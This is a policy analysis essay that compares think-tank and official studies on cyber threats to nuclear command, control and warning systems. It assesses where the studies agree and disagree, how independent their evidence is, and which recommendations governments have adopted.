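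They also agree that a loss of confidence can do as much harm as broken equipment. A missile that works perfectly does little to deter an attack if its owner and its enemies both doubt it. Unal and Lewis say that poor security would at best damage trust and at worst lead to an accidental launch. They add that allies who rely on another country's nuclear weapons might stop believing that those weapons protect them. This finding is hard to test, but Unal and Lewis suggested asking current and former officials how much they trusted their systems while making decisions, which would provide at least some data.

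Short decision times make both problems worse. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer count nearly 1,000 nuclear weapons ready for launch within minutes. If technicians need an hour to explain a false alarm, their explanation may come too late for a president who has less than ten minutes to decide. This concern applies most to the United States and Russia, and much less to Britain, whose submarines are normally at several days' notice to fire.

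### Where they disagree

#### Unauthorised launch

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider a forged launch order less credible than their other scenarios. Yet earlier in the report they write that a cyberattack could let an adversary take control of a nuclear weapon, and their key findings include a greater risk of unauthorised use. These statements are consistent only because Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer count theft as a route to unauthorised use. Unal and Lewis call an inadvertent launch or detonation the most severe consequence of a cyberattack, but do not estimate its likelihood.

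Blair took the danger of a forged order more seriously than NTI did, and he could point to a real security hole in the Navy's transmitter. But the Navy later changed its procedures, and a forger would still need valid codes, so the public evidence favours NTI's lower ranking for the United States. That ranking may not hold for a country that gives field commanders complete weapons and standing instructions in a crisis, as Khan expects Pakistan to do.

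#### The source of a false warning

NTI thinks a non-state group or a third party is the most plausible source of a faked missile attack, while Unal and Lewis call other states the biggest threat. They differ partly because Unal and Lewis have in mind governments that want to neutralise an enemy's weapons, and such a government has no reason to make the enemy fire them.

States have the means to interfere with warning systems. SIPRI's *The Role of Space Systems in Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) concludes that Chinese, Russian and American satellites are each vulnerable to the other two countries' methods of attack, including cyber operations. However, neither NTI nor Chatham House identifies a government with a reason to fake a missile attack. A faulty part, sunlight or human error caused each of the false alarms in military warning systems that these studies describe.

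#### Old equipment

Unal and Lewis worry about outdated software, but Des Browne, NTI's vice chair, suggested in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ask an Expert* (2017) that there might be benefits in keeping some old technology that is less vulnerable to cyberattack.

Older technology can be less or more vulnerable to cyberattack, depending partly on whether it runs software. An analogue telephone line has no software to infect, while a thirty-year-old computer may have flaws that its manufacturer no longer repairs. Unal and Lewis want analogue routes as a backup for digital ones, and NTI also recommends keeping some non-digital systems.

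Statistics about ordinary computers do not settle whether older software is safer. Unal and Lewis mention a report that WannaCry, malware that locked computers around the world in 2017, affected far more machines running Windows 7 than machines running the older Windows XP. They rightly refuse to conclude that XP is safer, since the result depends partly on how many people were using each version.

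#### Better defence or a new posture

The Pentagon's first priority was stronger networks, while NTI's was more time for decisions. As a member of NTI's study group, Lin said nuclear systems would probably stay vulnerable whatever improvements engineers made, so the nuclear posture had to change as well.

More time to decide helps with every kind of false alarm, including those not caused by hacking. It does not prevent a tampered warhead or a blocked launch order. A president who waits also needs a command system that still works after nuclear weapons have exploded.

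*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the American military's 2011 rules for missile warning, which give some idea of what this involves. The rules require some "endurable" parts of the system to keep working through every phase of a nuclear war, even if their performance gradually declines. A country that gave up launch on warning would depend more on such equipment. NTI's preferred change in posture would therefore be safer if the Pentagon's improvements came first, or at least at the same time.

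The foreword to NTI's report raises the question of whether nuclear deterrence has become "dangerously obsolete", but the recommendations start from the principle that the United States will need a safe and reliable deterrent as long as nuclear weapons remain central to its strategy. A reader can therefore accept all the practical advice without sharing the foreword's doubt about deterrence.

### How independent is the agreement?

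Several studies that reach the same conclusion independently are much stronger evidence than several that repeat one source. Suppose a reader gives a system an even chance of having a serious weakness, and thinks a study is three times as likely to report a weakness if one exists. Three independent studies reporting a weakness would raise the odds to 27 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3), or about 96%. If all three relied on the same earlier finding, the odds would be only 3 to 1, or 75%.

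#### Three claims and where they came from

The widely shared claim that the American military cannot count on its computers during a sophisticated attack goes back to the Defense Science Board's 2013 study. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer write that the board's reports and later discussions with experts led NTI to its conclusion. The concern about trust also comes partly from the board, which warned that an attack might leave commanders doubting their information and their control over their own forces.

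Browne's 2015 warning about British nuclear weapons also drew on the board's study. Browne then co-chaired NTI's group and co-signed the foreword, which opens with the same study. The British and American warnings therefore share a source, which is a good one because the board had official access, but citing it twice does not strengthen its findings.

Chatham House and NTI also both say that hackers could interfere with America's land-based missiles, and both cite Blair. Chatham House cites his 2017 article about the silos' internet connections, and NTI cites his 2010 article about the loss of contact with fifty missiles that year. The Air Force confirmed the loss of contact, so the evidence for it does not depend on Blair. The claim that a hacker could have caused the same failure is less well supported, because NTI states it in a single sentence and cites no test.

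The evidence overlaps most on false warnings. NTI cites a 2014 Chatham House report on nuclear near misses, co-written by Patricia Lewis, for the 1980 false alarm. Its sources on the possibility of spoofed warnings include an article by Lewis and David Livingstone. Unal and Lewis took their definition of spoofing from an earlier paper by Lewis and Livingstone. NTI's scenario of a faked attack therefore draws partly on work by one of the Chatham House authors.

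The Petrov case appears in almost all of this literature. NTI uses it, Su and colleagues take it from SIPRI's own record of incidents, and Chatham House chose it as one of three cases for another study of how leaders make nuclear decisions. These accounts all describe the same false alarm, so they count as one piece of evidence.

#### The same people

Futter, Lin and Acton all belonged to NTI's study group, so their writings cannot count as outside confirmation of NTI's report. NTI also took its definition of a cyberattack from a volume that Lin co-edited. When it advised governments to assume that their systems may already be compromised, it cited a paper by Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary who was also in the group.

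Publicity can make one study look like several. The University of Leicester's *New report finds nuclear weapons and related systems are increasingly vulnerable* presented NTI's findings and quoted Futter, an academic at the university. The quotation appears almost word for word in NTI's report.

Lewis is connected to both Chatham House and SIPRI. SIPRI's *Annual Review 2023* (2024) lists her on its governing board, and she was still a member when SIPRI published its 2025 study of AI. SIPRI states that the board is not responsible for the views in its publications, and there is no sign that Lewis influenced them. Her connection to both institutions is a reason to check whether they use the same evidence, but it is not grounds for assuming that one copied the other.

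Overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field. An organisation that wanted good advice about nuclear hacking in 2016 would naturally have invited Futter, Lin and Acton. The members also disagreed with one another, for example about delayed launch orders.

#### Evidence from outside the circle

STRATCOM's 2011 instruction independently supports one of the shared claims. The people responsible for missile warning wrote it for their own use, years before the Chatham House and NTI studies. According to Hayes, it states that operators can adjust the rate of mistaken reports, but that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Lin reviewed Hayes's commentary, but that does not affect the instruction's wording.

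Schneider and colleagues also produced new evidence by running an experiment rather than reinterpreting the same accidents. Their results support the general worry about NC3, but vulnerable teams did not rush to fire, which contradicts one popular version of that worry. Levite and colleagues add the views of Chinese specialists, who had their own reasons for concern.

The studies therefore agree most independently that warnings can be wrong and that fear of intrusion can affect decisions. Their agreement on how easily someone could hack a particular nuclear system is much less independent, because they repeatedly draw on the Defense Science Board, Blair and a few accidents.

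### The case for a smaller danger

Some military officers and academics, and even Browne, give reasons to think the danger is smaller. Lieutenant General Kowalski told senators that the Minuteman missile's command and control was invulnerable to intrusion. Lindsay stressed how hard it would be to get into NC3 and remain undetected. Browne called nuclear weapons and related systems "among the most highly secured" and listed three protections: isolation from the public internet, more than one warning system, and codes for arming and launching the weapons.

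#### Many safeguards at once

STRATCOM's instruction gives the best public description of the American backups. It lists ground radars, satellites that observe a launch from more than one angle, and a separate set of sensors for nuclear explosions. Messages travel by a fast route for everyday use and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. NORAD assesses a possible attack on North America, and STRATCOM can take over the assessment if the responsible command cannot make it. A central office strictly controls changes to equipment and procedures.

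The instruction also sets a higher standard for warnings of nuclear attack on the United States than for warnings of shorter-range missiles. Commanders abroad accept more false alarms because their troops may have little time to take cover. Warnings that could lead to nuclear retaliation are supposed to be unambiguous. A hacker would therefore find it much harder to convince the president of a nuclear attack than to cause a false alarm at an overseas base.

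A calculation with invented numbers shows why these safeguards matter. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 20 chance each year of getting into a warning network and, once inside, a 1 in 50 chance of making both satellites and radars appear to show an attack. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 20 chance that this happens during a serious crisis, and a 1 in 20 chance that officials are then fooled and the president fires. The combined chance is 1 in 400,000 a year.

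This calculation is weak because it treats the steps as unrelated. An attacker can wait for a crisis, so the 1 in 20 chance of bad timing might become a near certainty. Officials who already expect an attack might be fooled one time in five instead of one in twenty. With both changes, the chance is 1 in 5,000 a year, or about 1% over fifty years. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows that the two sides need to settle whether the safeguards fail separately or tend to fail together.

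Backups also protect better against lost messages than against false ones. If a sensor produces a false report, a second communications route only makes that report more likely to arrive. Using different kinds of sensor helps more, as long as nobody can alter both sets of data where they are combined. Sensors that detect nuclear explosions are particularly useful because they can show that the first missiles never landed, but this helps only if the president has waited that long before ordering a launch.

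The instruction provides only limited reassurance because it dates from 2011, and Hayes accepts that newer rules and equipment may have replaced much of what it describes.

#### People who refuse to believe the screen

Human judgement has caught false alarms so far. American officers identified one in 1980, and Petrov rejected another in 1983. Unal and Lewis, who are among the more worried researchers, also regard human judgement as vital.

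Two successes are a small sample, however. If people failed to recognise one serious false alarm in ten, they would still get two in a row right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). People also caught other false alarms, so the full record is better than two successes. But those false alarms were accidents, so they are weaker evidence of whether people would recognise a false warning that someone designed to be believed.

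#### Attackers who hold back

A government has good reason to avoid provoking a nuclear-armed enemy. Schneider found that past cyber operations did not generally make crises more violent. Ukraine's raid on Russia's bombers did not lead to nuclear use. Unal and Lewis give an example of restraint from September 2001, when Russia cancelled air force exercises and missile tests after the attacks on the United States. Russia had reason to avoid being misunderstood while American forces were tense.

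Unal and Lewis accept that open attacks on nuclear systems may seem too dangerous for any country to attempt, but argue that a state might instead plant hidden malware in peacetime and leave it inactive. Acton's argument is stronger because it does not require a reckless attacker. A cautious government might spy on a command network to reassure itself, and the other side might mistake this for sabotage. Restraint reduces the risk of deliberate attacks much more than the risk of such misunderstandings.

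#### Can the warnings themselves do harm?

The sceptics could also argue that if doubt about nuclear weapons is dangerous in itself, as the studies suggest, exaggerating the weapons' weaknesses may be dangerous too. NTI's foreword presents the weapons' vulnerability as a fact but cites no successful attack on them.

Debora Plunkett, another member of NTI's group, argues for looking for weaknesses anyway because adversaries are certainly looking for the same ones. This is a convincing argument for secret testing and repair, but less so for alarming public statements. Public pressure may, however, be what gets the testing done.

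### What governments have adopted

Governments have been readier to inspect their systems than to change how quickly they might use nuclear weapons. Most of the evidence is American.

| Recommendation | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fail-safe review | The United States completed one; no other state is known to have held a comprehensive review |
| Regular cyber assessment of NC3 | The United States requires one every year |
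| Human control over nuclear use | Five states have endorsed it in some form |
| Simpler and more resilient systems | Partly adopted in the United States |
| Public discussion of weaknesses | Very limited |
| More time to decide | No known adoption |
| Promise to stay out of other states' NC3 | No known agreement |

The clearest success for NTI's campaign is the American fail-safe review. According to NTI, the Biden administration announced in October 2022 that the review would cover nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning system, as Congress had required. Reviewers finished in 2024, but their findings are still not public.

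The earlier review's final report is available in redacted form, but it is a poor substitute. NTI (2026) explains that when the Pentagon published it in 1992, the reviewers thought the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared and were more concerned about the spread of nuclear weapons. In September 2026, NTI was still urging every nuclear-armed state to carry out a review.

The think tanks had less influence on the yearly cyber assessment. Congress required STRATCOM and US Cyber Command to carry it out under a law that took effect in December 2017, nine months before NTI published its report. The same law called for a plan to improve the cybersecurity of nuclear and other vital military systems. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer note that this matched the Defense Science Board's advice earlier that year. Congress was apparently following these Pentagon advisers rather than NTI.

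The American commitment to human control has survived a change of administration. The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, quotes the defence law for fiscal year 2025, which says that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing those decisions as well. This promise, like the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, seems to cover warning and advice, whereas the law mentions only execution. But the administration made it in a report for an international conference, so a later government could drop it more easily than a law.

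Work on resilience is harder to judge. The Navy and Air Force have spent heavily on command and control, but the Pentagon has also planned to connect more of its forces, which goes against Lin's advice to keep NC3 simple. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD’s Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) examined one part of the problem, whether command would survive a nuclear attack. The whole evaluation is classified, and there is no redacted version.

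This is far from the open discussion with the public, journalists and members of parliament that Unal and Lewis wanted. Legal requests do bring out some information. For example, the Nautilus Institute obtained a partly redacted copy of STRATCOM's warning instruction in 2018, seven years after it took effect. Such a delay may protect current operations while still letting researchers check how the system was meant to work.

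Governments show little sign of having accepted the case for more decision time. In March 2026 Robert Kadlec, an assistant secretary of defense, told a congressional hearing about a new review of American nuclear strategy. Liang (2026), in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, reports that the review would examine how large a force the country needs and whether to add shorter-range nuclear weapons. It might also consider alert levels in secret, so its stated scope does not prove that the Pentagon has rejected a slower posture. China seems to be moving towards launch on warning, the opposite of what NTI recommends.

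The proposed promise not to interfere with other countries' NC3 has made no more visible progress. American and Russian officials began discussing the idea in 2021, but Russia invaded Ukraine the following year and no public agreement has emerged.
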